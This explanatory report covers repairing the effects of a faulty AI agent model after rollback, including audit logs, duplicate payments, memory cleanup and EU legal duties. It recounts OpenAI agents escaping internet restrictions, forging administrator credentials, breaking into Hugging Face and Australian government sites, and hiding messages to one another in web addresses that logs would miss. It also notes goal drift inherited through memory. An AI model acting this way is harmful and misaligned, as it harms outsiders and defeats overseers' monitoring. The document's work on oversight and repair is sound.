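| Deployed code | It runs without a model | Replacing it or switching it off |

Even a cancelled command may keep running. In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, Joshi (2026) reports tests of Crewroom, Joshi's own desktop harness. In three trials, the agent started a 30-second command, and Joshi pressed Ctrl-C, the usual keystroke for stopping a program, four seconds later. The harness immediately reported that the command had been "aborted before completion", but the command finished all three times. In one further trial, the harness reported that a command had timed out after three seconds, but that command also finished.

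A company that believes such a report will leave the command's effects off its repair list. Killing the whole harness worked better, since the command died with it in all three trials. But Joshi has seen commands outlive a crash in other harnesses, and in 15 of 88 Crewroom runs, programs started by tools were still running one second after the harness exited. These results come from one harness in its non-interactive mode, so they don't give a general failure rate, but they are a good reason to check the computer's list of running programs. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) found that cancellation and timeouts did not always prevent later effects across the agent frameworks (toolkits for building agents) it tested.

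Queues can outlast a restart by design. Crewroom saves messages that arrive while the agent is busy and delivers them after its engine restarts, which is normally what users want. After a rollback, however, the restored model may receive instructions that the faulty version's helpers sent. Joshi also warns of a marker that makes a harness resume work after a crash. If the marker survives a deliberate stop, the next restart continues the stopped work.

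Scheduled jobs are harder to notice because they may start hours later, when nobody is watching. *Always-On Agents* describes a design that checks a delayed action again just before it runs and blocks it if the conditions for its approval no longer hold. The company could make the model version one of those conditions, so that a job approved under the faulty version would wait for a person to review it.

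According to Joshi, some harnesses give a helper agent the main agent's model, while others give it a fixed one. Helpers with a fixed model may stay on the faulty version after the company rolls back the main agent. Some harnesses also switch to a backup model when the main one is overloaded, so a faulty version left on the backup list could come back into use.

A credential usually works until it expires or someone revokes it. An expiry time is a loose limit, because in an hour one of the company's agents would make about 15 changes and a faster one might make thousands. *Always-On Agents*, a survey, describes a system that instead limits how many times a credential can be used, and another in which a helper's authority runs out soon after its parent stops signalling that it is still running. The survey finds little work on what happens when agents have passed their rights on to others,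 so the company may have to trace those rights by hand.

Restoring a backup can also bring back a used credential. Zheng and colleagues cite a user's report that a single-use token reappeared in Vault, a program that stores credentials, after someone restored a snapshot. The company should therefore revoke credentials again after restoring any backup.

Deployed code is easy to overlook. If the faulty version deployed a program that reorders stock every night, that program will place tonight's order whichever model the company uses. It may also have a credential separate from the agent's.

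### Why an agent may pay twice

An agent returned to a checkpoint has no record of what it did after that checkpoint, so it may repeat that work. This is similar to the output commit problem.

Payment services' standard protection against this is an idempotency key, an identifier the caller attaches to a request so that the service can recognise a repeat and carry the request out only once. Suppose a shop's program requests a $40 refund with the key A17, and the connection drops before the answer arrives. The program sends the request again with the same key. The service finds A17 in its records and returns the first answer without issuing a second refund.

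The protection fails if the second request has a different key. An ordinary program can save its key or compute it the same way each time. But if a language model generated A17 and the harness restores a checkpoint from before then, the model will probably generate a different key, such as K52. The service then treats the request as new, and the customer receives $80. Removing deliberate randomness from the model's output doesn't reliably prevent this, because small rounding differences in the hardware can still change the text.

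Zheng and colleagues tested this by running Claude Code on Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, with simulated outside services, including a bank that checked for duplicate identifiers. They placed the checkpoint just before the irreversible action. All ten runs that returned to the checkpoint carried out the action twice, while none of the ten runs without a restoration did. This shows that restoration caused the duplicates. It doesn't show how often agents repeat payments in ordinary use, because the test had every restored run finish the action before returning to the checkpoint.

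They also surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found reports of unwanted or repeated effects in every one, at least 45 in total. Users reported that CrewAI sent emails twice, n8n repeated charges, and OpenHands repeated commits. None of the 12 guarantees that a tool call takes effect exactly once. The counts can't be used to rank the frameworks, because popular ones attract more reports. Some of the repeats also followed an approval or an interruption rather than a return to a checkpoint.

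The frameworks themselves cause some of the repeated actions. *Resume Means Resume*, a second study by Khan (2026), tested five of them with fixed programs in place of a language model, so no rewording was possible. CrewAI ran completed steps again, although its documentation says it doesn't. LangGraph kept finished work when a run paused for approval but repeated some of it after Khan killed the process. LlamaIndex Workflows repeats some work by design and tells developers to make that work safe to repeat. Moving an agent from one framework to another could therefore introduce duplicates without warning.

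Restarting many processes at once can also repeat an action. When several processes resumed the same paused approval, nearly all of them carried out the approved action, so a single approval could lead to several payments. In Khan's fix, the first process claims the approval in shared storage and the software blocks the others.

### Returning the recorded answer

The remedy that Zheng and colleagues propose, ACRFence, would sit between the agent and its tools:

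1. It records each irreversible tool call and the answer.
2. After a restoration, a second language model compares any new request with the record. It ignores details that change from run to run, such as identifiers and times, and compares those that show what the agent wants, such as the amount and the recipient.
3. If the two requests mean the same thing, ACRFence returns the recorded answer and sends nothing.
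4. If they differ, it blocks the request, shows the earlier record and requires an explicit decision to start a new branch of work.

Zheng and colleagues had not built or tested ACRFence when they published the design. The comparing model could also make mistakes. If it mistakes a new refund for an old one, the customer gets nothing and the agent proceeds as if it had paid her.

The fourth step matters most when the rollback replaced a faulty model. Suppose the faulty version paid the wrong supplier and the restored model tries to pay the right one. The recipients differ, so ACRFence would block the payment and show the earlier one. That is a good time for a person to step in, because the company still has to recover the first payment. But if the faulty version paid the right supplier for an order nobody wanted, and the restored model repeats the request, ACRFence would return the old answer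 without checking whether the first payment was right, and the mistake would remain.

A simpler measure is to have the harness, not the model, create the idempotency key. The harness could build it from the order number and type of action, so a reworded refund request would carry the same key. But this would also block a genuine second refund on the same order, unless the developer adds something to tell the two apart.

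Sometimes the harness stops while a tool is running, so no result is recorded. Crewroom then tells the model that the outcome is unknown and that it should check before repeating the call. For a payment, the agent or a member of staff can look for the transfer in the bank's records.

### What the restored model inherits

The restored model may follow notes, memories and instructions that the faulty version saved. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that a replacement model can act on goals its predecessor wrote to memory. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in a simulated stock-trading task. Models that normally kept to their assigned goal often drifted from it after reading the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently.

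Deleting the bad note may not be enough either. Suppose the faulty version wrote itself a rule to refund damaged lamps without asking for a photo, then made thirty refunds that way. The company deletes the rule but keeps the record of the refunds. When the restored model reviews past work for lessons, it may conclude that the shop doesn't ask for photos and write the rule again. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) calls this error reproduction. It reports associations between earlier and later rules that fit the idea but don't show that the old rules caused the new ones.

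Wang and colleagues propose storing only what the agent did and how it turned out. The agent works out new guidance for each task and then discards it. This gave the highest success rate in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark. They did not test it for repairing a faulty agent's memory, and the records of the thirty refunds could still mislead the model. But the company would at least have no stored rules or summaries to find and remove.

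Only 27 of the 435 works surveyed in *Always-On Agents* have a rollback mechanism. Some of these just compensate for half-finished tasks or undo outside effects, so even fewer may be able to roll back memory itself. By comparison, 269 of the works deal with retrieving stored information and 66 with forgetting it.

Restoring a checkpoint of the memory from before the faulty version went live also loses whatever the agents correctly learned since. Removing only the bad entries requires a record of which entries came from which. Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, describe a system that uses such a record:

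1. Someone identifies the bad entries.
2. The system finds every summary, saved answer or skill that came from them, directly or through other entries.
3. It withdraws all of these before repairing any, so that no agent can use them in the meantime.
4. It rebuilds what it can from sound material, and returns an entry to use only if the entry passes a check and everything it depends on has been repaired too.

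In six existing memory systems, between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected entries stayed available after a source had changed or disappeared. MemoRepair left 0% available, but its design guarantees that result as long as the record of sources is complete. It brought back only 5% to 45% of the entries it had considered rebuilding, depending on the test, so a company that cleans its agents' memory this thoroughly should expect to lose a good deal of what was stored.

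Rebuilding also works much better with the original history. In *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, Goyal and Ray (2026) gave one small model notes written by another. The target was 90% of the accuracy the new model reached with its own notes. Repairs that used only the old notes missed this target in all 48 cases, while repairs that used the full history reached it in 34 of 48 cases in one direction of the switch. These notes were incomplete rather than written by a faulty model, but the same limit applies because rewriting can't recover a fact the notes left out.

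Finding the bad entries is a separate problem. *memorywire* (2026) reports a test of seven ways to clean a memory containing 30 planted bad entries. Methods score higher for removing bad entries, keeping good ones and preventing the bad ones from returning. Doing nothing and wiping everything both score 0. Deleting entries by their recorded source scored highest, at 0.64. Searching the text for suspicious content scored 0.036 because it looked for signs of tampering, and the bad entries were plausible statements.

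A faulty model's notes are harder to separate by source, because they come from the company's own agent. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) describes a memory that became 99% false even though the agent wrote its notes in good faith. The memory contained no planted text for a detector to find. The company therefore needs to know which model version wrote each entry. Even then, deleting everything the faulty version wrote would also remove correct notes, such as a customer's new address.

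### The order of work

These findings imply an order for the company to follow, although nobody has tested the whole sequence:

1. **Stop new actions.** The company pauses its agents, their helpers, the queues and the schedules, and switches off any deployed code it suspects. It then checks that the programs they started have really ended.
2. **Revoke credentials.** This limits the damage from anything the first step missed, since a forgotten job can't make a payment with a credential that the bank rejects. Staff need separate credentials for the repair work. If the company can't find all its agents quickly, it should revoke their credentials first.
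3. **Drain the queues.** Engineers often use "drain" to mean letting waiting jobs finish. Here the company has to take the jobs out without running them, and keep only those that a person or a sound model has checked.
4. **Check memory.** The company withdraws what the faulty version wrote and anything that came from it, then returns the entries that pass a check. It also compares unfinished tasks with the records of banks and other services, so that the restored agents know which steps are already complete.
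5. **Restart.** The company issues new credentials and confirms that every agent, helper and backup setting names the restored model. It is safer to start one agent and watch its first few tasks than to start all forty at once, because a leftover instruction or a repeated payment will then show up once instead of forty times.

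## What must an audit log contain for past actions to be found and repaired?

To correct its agents' mistakes, the invented company needs an audit log, a lasting record of what each agent did, when, under whose authority and with which model version.

The company needs different information from the log to find the affected actions, work out who was responsible for them and carry out the repairs. The model version is enough to find a payment, but the bank will want its own reference number before it looks for the money. The outcome of a dispute over who bears the loss may depend on what the agent had permission to do.

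### What an entry contains

Suppose an agent misreads an invoice and saves the wrong bank account number in a supplier's record at 10:00. At 11:20 another agent looks up the record and pays $500 into that account by ACH. The two log entries might look like this:

| Field | Record edit | Payment | Mainly needed for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry number | 4127 | 9350 | All three jobs |
| Time | 10:00:12 | 11:20:04 | Finding |
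| Model version | 8 | 8 | Finding |
| Agent | Agent 12 | Agent 31 | Finding, responsibility |
| User who set the task | Purchasing manager | Accounts clerk | Responsibility |
| Authority | May edit supplier records | May pay listed suppliers up to $1,000 | Responsibility |
| Tool and arguments | Update supplier 88: account ending 7714 | ACH transfer: $500 to account ending 7714 | All three jobs |
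| Result | Saved as version 7 of the record | Accepted | Finding, repair |
| Outside service's reference | None | The bank's number for the transfer | Repair |
| Prior-state copy | Link to version 6: account ending 2290 | None | Repair |
| Action that led to this one | Entry 4126: read an invoice | Entry 9349: looked up version 7 of supplier 88 | Finding, responsibility |

The harness should record the model version with every call, because the model can change partway through a conversation, for example when the harness switches to a backup. It should also record the version that the developer's service reports, not just the name the deployer requested, because deployers often use a general name that the developer can assign to new weights overnight.

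The log should also record the system prompt's version. OpenAI first tried to fix its flattering GPT-4o update by changing the system prompt, so the model version alone wouldn't show whether an answer came before or after that change.

The authority field should name the exact permission the agent relied on, because "permitted" is too vague. *Always-On Agents* argues that a commitment to an outsider must stay traceable to the stored information that authorised it. A saved credential may still work long after the user meant it to lapse, and a saved preference may fill in part of a tool call without anyone choosing it. If the entry names the permission, the company can tell whether the agent broke a rule or followed a bad one. The field can also hold a signed payment mandate as evidence.

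The bank's reference matters because all 360 payments in the example were for $500, so the bank can't identify the wrong ones by amount.

A link to a copy of the prior state is useful only while the copy exists. Waghmare and Sufi require a deployer that relies on such copies to declare what it saves, how to restore it and how long it keeps it. They also require the deployer to put a reference to each copy in the audit record.

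Existing software covers some of these fields. OpenTelemetry, an open standard that many companies use to follow a request through their systems, gives each step an identifier and records which step started it. But companies often keep only a sample of these records to save space. A sample is enough to find out why a website is slow, but a company repairing payments needs every record. There is little evidence on what deployed agents record. A pilot test in *Always-On Agents* found that current agent memory software doesn't expose some fields for governing stored information.

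### Finding the 3,600 actions

If the faulty model is version 8, the search is short:

```
model_version = 8
AND changes_something = yes
AND result is not "refused"
```

In the example, this returns 3,600 entries. It includes actions whose outcome is unknown, since some of those may have taken effect.

Version 8 should have stopped at 15:00, six hours after it went live, but the search has no end time so that it also finds later entries. Any such entry means that an agent or one of its helpers is still using version 8.

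The search misses actions that no model took, such as orders placed by a program that version 8 deployed, because their entries contain no model version. To find them, the company has to look for entries that list one of the 120 deployments, or any job the agents scheduled, as the cause.

A log that leaves out reads to save space also misses lookups that changed something. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking internal cybersecurity tests got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents had left messages for one another inside web addresses that a shared page then listed. Requesting a web address normally counts as a read, so such a log would have no record of these messages.

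### Following one wrong account number

Suppose the supplier reports that its $500 hasn't arrived. The staff search for supplier 88 and find the payment, entry 9350. Its last field points to the lookup, which returned version 7 of the supplier's record. The edit in entry 4127 created version 7, and the agent made that edit because of what it read in the invoice.

Next they look for everything else that used version 7. They find a second payment and an email telling the supplier that the money is on its way. The log now gives them what they need for each repair:

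- They restore the old account number from version 6, so that no further payment goes astray.
- They give the bank its reference numbers for the two transfers and ask it to reverse them within the five banking days.
- They send the supplier a correction.

They should also check which other agents read the same invoice, because if its layout confused one agent it may have confused others.

Like dependency tracing in databases, tracing an agent's error through later actions works only if the log shows what each lookup returned, and the trace ends when a person passes the error on.

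### Writing the entry before the action

The harness should write a log entry before it passes a request to the tool, then add the result when it arrives. If it logs the request only afterwards and crashes in between, a payment can go out without a trace in the log. When the entry is written first, a crash leaves it without a result, so staff can see that the outcome is unknown. Databases record their own changes in the same order, a technique called write-ahead logging.

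The deployer's software must also save a copy of the prior state before the agent changes it. Waghmare and Sufi's scheme requires the software to confirm that it has saved the copy before the agent makes the change. If the copy fails, the action loses its "restorable" rating.

Under this rule, the harness has to hold any action it can't log, so a full disk on the log server could stop all forty agents. A company might let harmless lookups continue in that case and hold everything else.

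### Detecting changes to the log

Someone who wants to hide a mistake may alter the log. A hash chain makes this detectable. The software computes each entry's hash, a short code, from the entry and the previous entry's hash: *h*ₙ = H(entryₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁).

Here is a toy version for a log of three payments. To get each code, multiply the previous code by 7 (starting from 0), add the amount, and take the remainder after dividing by 97:

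| Entry | Original amount | Original code | Altered amount | Recomputed code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500 | 15 | $50 | 50 |
| 2 | $40 | 48 | $40 | 2 |
| 3 | $300 | 54 | $300 | 23 |

If someone changes the first payment to $50 and leaves the codes alone, the first code no longer fits. If he recomputes all three codes, the log is consistent again, but it now ends in 23 instead of 54. The company can catch this if it regularly sends the latest code to an outsider, such as its auditor, who will still have the 54. (In this toy version he could easily find another amount with the same code. A real hash function makes that impractical.)

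If the company sends the code once an hour, someone could still rewrite up to an hour's entries, or 600 changes at the company's rate, without detection. The chain also can't show what an altered entry used to contain or whether an entry was false from the start.

The log should be kept on a separate system, where the harness can add entries but nobody using the agents' credentials can change them. In the July incident, OpenAI's agents forged administrator credentials for an internal service and later gained administrator access to a research cluster. With that access, they could presumably have altered any log stored there.

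### Why the agent's own account isn't enough

The harness should build each log entry from the request it actually sent and the response it received. Asking the agent is the quickest way to find out what it did, but if the harness has shortened the conversation, the model may fill the gaps with plausible guesses. An agent can also be wrong about the effects of its actions, as Replit's was about whether its deletion could be reversed.

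The agent's written reasoning is worth keeping in a separate field. OpenAI's investigators reviewed the agents' reasoning along with their actions and final outputs. One agent involved in the break-in had written, "This is arguably unauthorized", which a list of its tool calls would not have shown. Such evidence can help a developer correct the model, but it helps little with repairing the damage.

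Even the harness records only part of what happens. If an agent runs a cleanup script that deletes thousands of files, the harness records one command. OpenAI's agents reached the internet by making an internal service that normally downloads software packages send requests on their behalf. In a log that listed only the services each agent contacted, those requests would have looked like ordinary downloads.

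The company can check its log against other people's records, such as bank statements. A payment that appears only on the statement was not logged, and one that appears only in the log may never have gone out.

### OpenAI's review of its agents' past actions

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI began the largest known review of its kind, searching its records for other cases in which its agents had affected outsiders. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that the company is working backwards from the incident one month at a time, through both training and testing records.

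The records come to about 50 petabytes. According to Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*, OpenAI starts with a broad search, uses AI to narrow the results in three passes, and has human investigators look at each remaining case. This takes about 7,000 AI chips and costs more than half a million dollars a day, or roughly $3 per chip per hour, so the figure probably covers computing and little else.

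By 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations. It sends a notice when a model got past an organisation's security controls without authorisation or disrupted its services, and it leans towards sending one when the case is unclear. The total is therefore not a count of successful break-ins. OpenAI sorts what it has found into five kinds:

- getting past access controls
- using credentials that someone had left exposed
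- slipping commands or database queries into a service's input
- reaching the internal workings of running software
- "agent spam", meaning posts on other people's websites that may need cleaning up

OpenAI also found 53 cases in which agents had posted user-supplied images to image-hosting sites under unlisted links. The hosting companies helped OpenAI remove most of the images. About a month into the review, OpenAI had found nothing else on the scale of the Hugging Face break-in.

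The Australian cases show how long such a search can take. In June, agents got into several government websites without authorisation during training and testing. One task was to research public spending per person on medicines for skin conditions, so a search for suspicious tasks would probably have missed that activity. OpenAI found the activity in mid-August and notified the first four agencies between 10 and 24 September. It says the agents accessed no individual patient, medical or crime records.

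Another case came to light only on 29 September. In June, agents had accessed a New South Wales government website and unpublished historical data on bushfires. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026) cites a Guardian report that attributed the delay to the volume of data. OpenAI informed the state government after a 48-hour review.

A company that kept its logs for 30 days would have had no logs left to search by then. Most deadlines for reversing payments would also have passed. The company therefore needs to keep its logs for much longer than it expects a fault to stay hidden.

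OpenAI's review was far from finished in September, and the company expected it to need significant time and resources. *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* (Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz, 2026) cites two people briefed on the matter who said the company was still working out the full extent of the agent activity two months after disclosing the break-in. At the end of September, OpenAI still expected to find more cases, some of them months old. It was handling the cases with the most serious effects on outsiders first, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*.

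The invented company's search takes seconds because it only selects actions by version number. OpenAI presumably knew which models had run in each test, but it had the harder job of deciding which of an enormous number of actions had harmed someone, which a version number doesn't show. The invented company will face the same job on a smaller scale when it examines its 3,600 actions.

A search for one model version could also have missed part of the damage. An unreleased research model carried out most of the break-in, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol copied private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset.

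OpenAI improved its monitoring software's ability to recognise the behaviour in the incident before using the software on older records. That should help the software find similar cases, but it may still miss a kind of harm that nobody has noticed yet.

A log can shorten the exposure window only if a person or program reads it while the agents work. Much of the evidence existed before the break-in. An OpenAI team had seen agents using an improvised message board in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in July didn't know how significant it was. The company's monitors weren't running on the tests involved. When OpenAI later ran its current monitors on the records, it concluded that they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

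### When the agent belongs to someone else

Neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI could have given a full account of the break-in at Hugging Face from its own log. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events and could tell that an autonomous agent system was behind them, but not which model. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents four days later.

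Alan Chan and colleagues proposed a partial answer in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024). Each running copy of an AI system, such as a single chat session, would have an identifier that anyone dealing with it could use to look up information about the system. After an incident, investigators would know whom to investigate, and someone facing a malfunctioning agent would know whom to ask to shut it down.

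This would help a great deal with ordinary mistakes. A supplier that received a strange order for 500 boxes could report the identifier, and the deployer could search its log for everything else that agent did. The invented company can get some of the benefit now by putting its log entry number in the reference line of each payment and order.

Identifiers would probably not have helped Hugging Face. The agents were using other people's credentials and getting around the limits on their internet access, so they had no reason to identify themselves. An impostor could also copy another agent's identifier unless the deployer signs each one in a way that others can check.

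### What a log can't do, and what it must protect

A log alone does not restore anything. Waghmare and Sufi point out that it may meet the first of their three conditions for restoration, a full record of the earlier state, but not the other two. For example, the company may know that the supplier's record used to contain 2290 but lack permission to change it back.

A log also covers only the company's side of each exchange. It may show that an agent emailed a supplier about a large order, but the company has to ask the supplier to find out that it then hired two people to fill the order.

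Logs also hold a lot of personal data, because the arguments of a tool call may include a customer's address, medical details or the full text of a complaint. A complete record of what forty agents have handled would be valuable to a thief, so the company should replace passwords and keys with labels before writing an entry, restrict who can read the log and record each time someone reads it.

It can also store the text of messages separately and put only a link and a hash in the entry. If a customer then has the right to have her data deleted, the company can delete the text without breaking the hash chain. (A hash of something short, such as a phone number, needs a secret random value mixed in, or someone could find the number by trying them all.)

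Deleting message texts protects privacy but makes past actions harder to repair. If the company deletes texts after 30 days and discovers a fault after three months, it will know that an agent wrote to 900 people but not what the agent said. It could keep the texts of promises and agreements longer than those of routine delivery updates, since wrong promises are more likely to need repair.

### What the law requires

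Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, including many that help decide who gets a job or a loan, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires providers, the Act's word for developers, to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26 puts a similar duty on deployers. Other laws, including data protection law, can change these periods.

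The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date its duties would start for most high-risk uses. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these duties, most of them until December 2027 at the latest.

Six months would have been long enough for the Australian cases. But the invented company's agents sell lamps and pay suppliers, which probably isn't a high-risk use, so these articles wouldn't apply to them. The Act sets out the purposes of logging, such as spotting risks and monitoring the system in use, but it lists the minimum fields to record only for certain systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Other systems' logs could meet the Act's requirements without containing a bank's reference number or a link to a prior-state copy.

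Other rules leave similar gaps. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Seven contained binding requirements for stopping AI systems, and none fully specified what the operator must preserve when it stops one. He proposes giving supervising authorities and independent evaluators an enforceable right to the evidence needed to decide whether to stop a system. His proposal doesn't name customers and suppliers who have lost money, though they would need some of the same records.

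## Who has the duty to repair what an agent did?

A repair needs someone who knows about the mistake, someone with access to what the agent changed, and someone to pay. After a model rollback, these are often different organisations. The developer may understand the fault best, but it can't log in to its customers' bank accounts. The deployer can correct its own records but not its supplier's. A bank or hosting company can restore what it holds, but may not know that anything is wrong.

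| What the agent did | Who tends to notice first | Who can put it right | Who bears the cost at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted the deployer's records | The deployer | The deployer | The deployer |
| Paid the wrong supplier | The supplier still waiting for its money | The recipient or its bank | The deployer |
| Gave a customer false information | The customer | The deployer, if she hasn't acted on it yet | The customer |
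| Deleted data at a hosting company | The deployer | The hosting company | The deployer |
| Broke into a stranger's system | The stranger, or the developer from its logs | The stranger | The stranger |

The developer can't repair any of the five, even if its model caused them all, and it may not have to pay for them in full. Developers' standard business terms commonly limit what they owe a customer to the fees the customer paid in the past year. Suppose the invented company pays $12,000 a year for its model and loses $18,000 to wrong payments. Even if it proves the developer was to blame, it may recover only $12,000.

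The owner of a system that an agent broke into isn't bound by that limit, because the owner has no contract with the developer. But the owner usually has to show that the developer or deployer was legally at fault, which is hard without their logs.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act separates fixing an AI system from compensating people it has already harmed, and deals almost entirely with the fixing. Similarly, when a car maker recalls a model with bad brakes, it fixes the brakes, but compensating people who have already crashed is a separate matter.

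Under Article 20 of the Act, if the provider of a high-risk system has reason to think that the system breaks the Act's rules, the provider must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and inform distributors and deployers. Under Article 26, a deployer that has reason to think the system presents a risk, even when used as instructed, must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

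Suppose an employer's hiring agent wrongly rejects 400 applicants in a week. The employer suspends the agent, and the developer rolls back the model and tells its other customers. Both have done what these two articles require, but the 400 people still don't have an interview. An applicant can ask the employer to explain the system's part in the decision and can complain to an authority, but Perez points out that the authority only has to take the complaint into account. Discrimination or data protection law may entitle her to more, if she finds out about the fault.

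The duty to correct the system can also move away from the company best able to do so. A deployer that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, becomes the provider under the Act. The original provider must then cooperate and give technical help, mainly so that the new provider can show the system complies. Perez notes that the new provider may be less able to stop the system than the old one.

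Article 73 of the EU AI Act comes closest to addressing the harm itself. A provider must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, within 10 days if someone has died, and within two days if the incident is a widespread infringement or seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. It must then investigate and take corrective action. EU product law generally uses "corrective action" to mean ending a breach of the rules, so Article 73 probably doesn't require compensation. The provider also mustn't alter the system during its investigation in a way that could hide the cause, unless it tells the authorities first, so a developer that rolls back a model should keep the faulty version.

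### Which duties apply in December 2026

Most of these duties haven't started. A July 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, moved the start of Articles 20 and 26 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

The duty to report under Article 73 formally began on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. But it binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk start in December 2027. Under the amendment, the Act will cover a high-risk system already on the market by then only if its design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 in any case. A developer that releases a hiring agent today therefore probably has nothing to report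 under Article 73 yet.

Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, do have a duty to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office under Article 55, as the law firm Latham & Watkins notes. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that the July amendment didn't postpone the duties on general-purpose models. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall such a model, and can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This power also covers only the model, not the effects it has already had.

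### Laws that reach the damage

Product liability law makes a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defective product, even if the manufacturer was not careless. The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly counts software as a product, but it covers only products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, so it will not cover any agent in use before then.

Under the directive, individuals can claim compensation for injury, damage to property and the loss of data that they don't use for work. If an agent deletes a family's photographs, the family may be able to claim the cost of recovering them, though not if a free backup exists. Businesses can't claim, and neither can someone whose only loss is financial. Neither Crane, whose company lost its live database, nor the invented company that made 36 wrong payments would have had a claim. In the US, product liability is mostly state law, and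 courts generally don't allow claims for purely financial losses either.

A few laws require someone to undo the effect itself. Under the US TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, a person can ask an online platform to remove an intimate image of them posted without their consent, including one made with AI. The platform has 48 hours to remove it and must make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. China's 2023 rules for generative AI require a provider that discovers illegal content to remove it and stop producing it.

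The American law puts the duty on whoever has access, regardless of fault, and lets the affected person start the process. This suits cases where the person who knows about the harm lacks the access needed to repair it. The law works because removing an image is easy for a platform, which rarely has a good reason to keep it. A bank would find it much harder to take $500 back from its own customer.

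| Duty | Who has it | In force in early December 2026? | Effects already produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, withdraw, disable or recall (Article 20) | Developers of high-risk systems | No | Not covered |
| Suspend use (Article 26) | Deployers of high-risk systems | No | Not covered |
| Report serious incidents (Article 73) | Developers of high-risk systems | Formally, but perhaps binding nobody yet | Reported and investigated |
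| Report serious incidents (Article 55) | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Yes | Reported |
| Pay for defective products | Manufacturers, including software makers | From 9 December, for new products | Compensated, for some private losses |
| Remove intimate images | Platforms covered by US law | Yes | Removed on request |

None of these would help the invented company or its suppliers. They have to rely on negligence law and the ordinary rules for payments and contracts.

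### How often anyone stops a harmful system

In Perez's study of reported incidents, about 80% of the harmful systems kept running, which gives some idea of what happens without clear duties. Institutions stopped most of the 241 systems that were stopped. Companies withdrew 76, government bodies halted 58, courts 41, and platforms or cloud providers 34. A technical cut-off inside the system stopped only 32.

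The study doesn't measure repair. Perez doesn't count a system as stopped if the only response was an apology, a later patch, a lawsuit or a withdrawal after the harm was complete. One system he counts as unstopped is a security robot that ran into a small child at a shopping mall, although the mall took its robots out of service within days. We therefore can't work out from the 80% figure how many victims received a refund or a correction.

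The coding is another reason to treat Perez's findings with care. The two language models that coded the cases, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, agreed about 80% of the time on what had stopped the system (a kappa of 0.46), but only 60% of the time on whether stopping it would have been feasible (0.32). Perez settled the disagreements under rules he had fixed beforehand, and decided those involving agentic systems or physical harm himself. When he rechecked 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed, he changed five. His findings on why nobody stopped the systems are less reliable than his finding that most kept running, which looks fairly reliable because resolving the contested cases the other way raises that share to 86%.

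Perez found that in 632 of the 972 cases where nobody stopped the system, a stop was possible in principle but something it required was missing. In 506 of those cases, the means existed but nobody had the legal authority to require their use. For agentic systems, however, the technology was missing in 30 of 35 cases. Of those 30, 23 were vehicles or robots and only six were software agents, so the study provides little evidence about agents that edit records and pay suppliers.

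His survey of the law supports this. The seven instruments with binding duties to stop are the EU's AI Act, a California law on labelling AI content, two sets of Chinese rules, two Korean acts and Vietnam's AI law. Only the EU law, the Vietnamese law and one of the Korean acts provide for stopping a system in operation. A bill introduced in the US House in July 2026, the AI Kill Switch Act, does include something like a model rollback. The government would have to consider requiring developers to be able to move an operation to a backup system or an earlier version. Developers would also have to preserve the model's weights and records when the government orders a stop, which would help anyone doing repairs later.

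Perez identifies six places where someone could halt an agent, from the model down to the power supply, and notes that none of them undoes a sent message or a completed payment. He therefore proposes a second layer of law for harm that a stop comes too late to prevent. Hospitals, banks and utilities would have to maintain a minimum service during an AI failure. The law would require a hold period for specified actions. Individuals would have a right to keep copies of their medical and financial records where no agent can reach them.

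He describes this layer as one that would "contain and repair harm already under way", but his measures mostly contain it. None of them specifies who has to find the affected people or pay them back. He would also limit hold periods to actions whose potential harm justifies the delay.

### Shared infrastructure for undoing actions

The party that knows about a mistake often can't quickly reach the party that can reverse it. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Alan Chan and colleagues propose "rollback infrastructure" to connect them. It would include tools for voiding an agent's action and a standard way to request this. Banks already void fraudulent payments and social networks take down posts, but Chan and colleagues want such services to be easier to use, able to handle many more requests, and available in areas that have none.

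They give three uses. A user whose agent malfunctioned could have its actions undone. The operator of a channel where agents talk to one another could unsend a message that hijacks any agent that reads it. And two users could let their agents trade on the condition that the deal is cancelled if a neutral third party finds that one agent manipulated the other.

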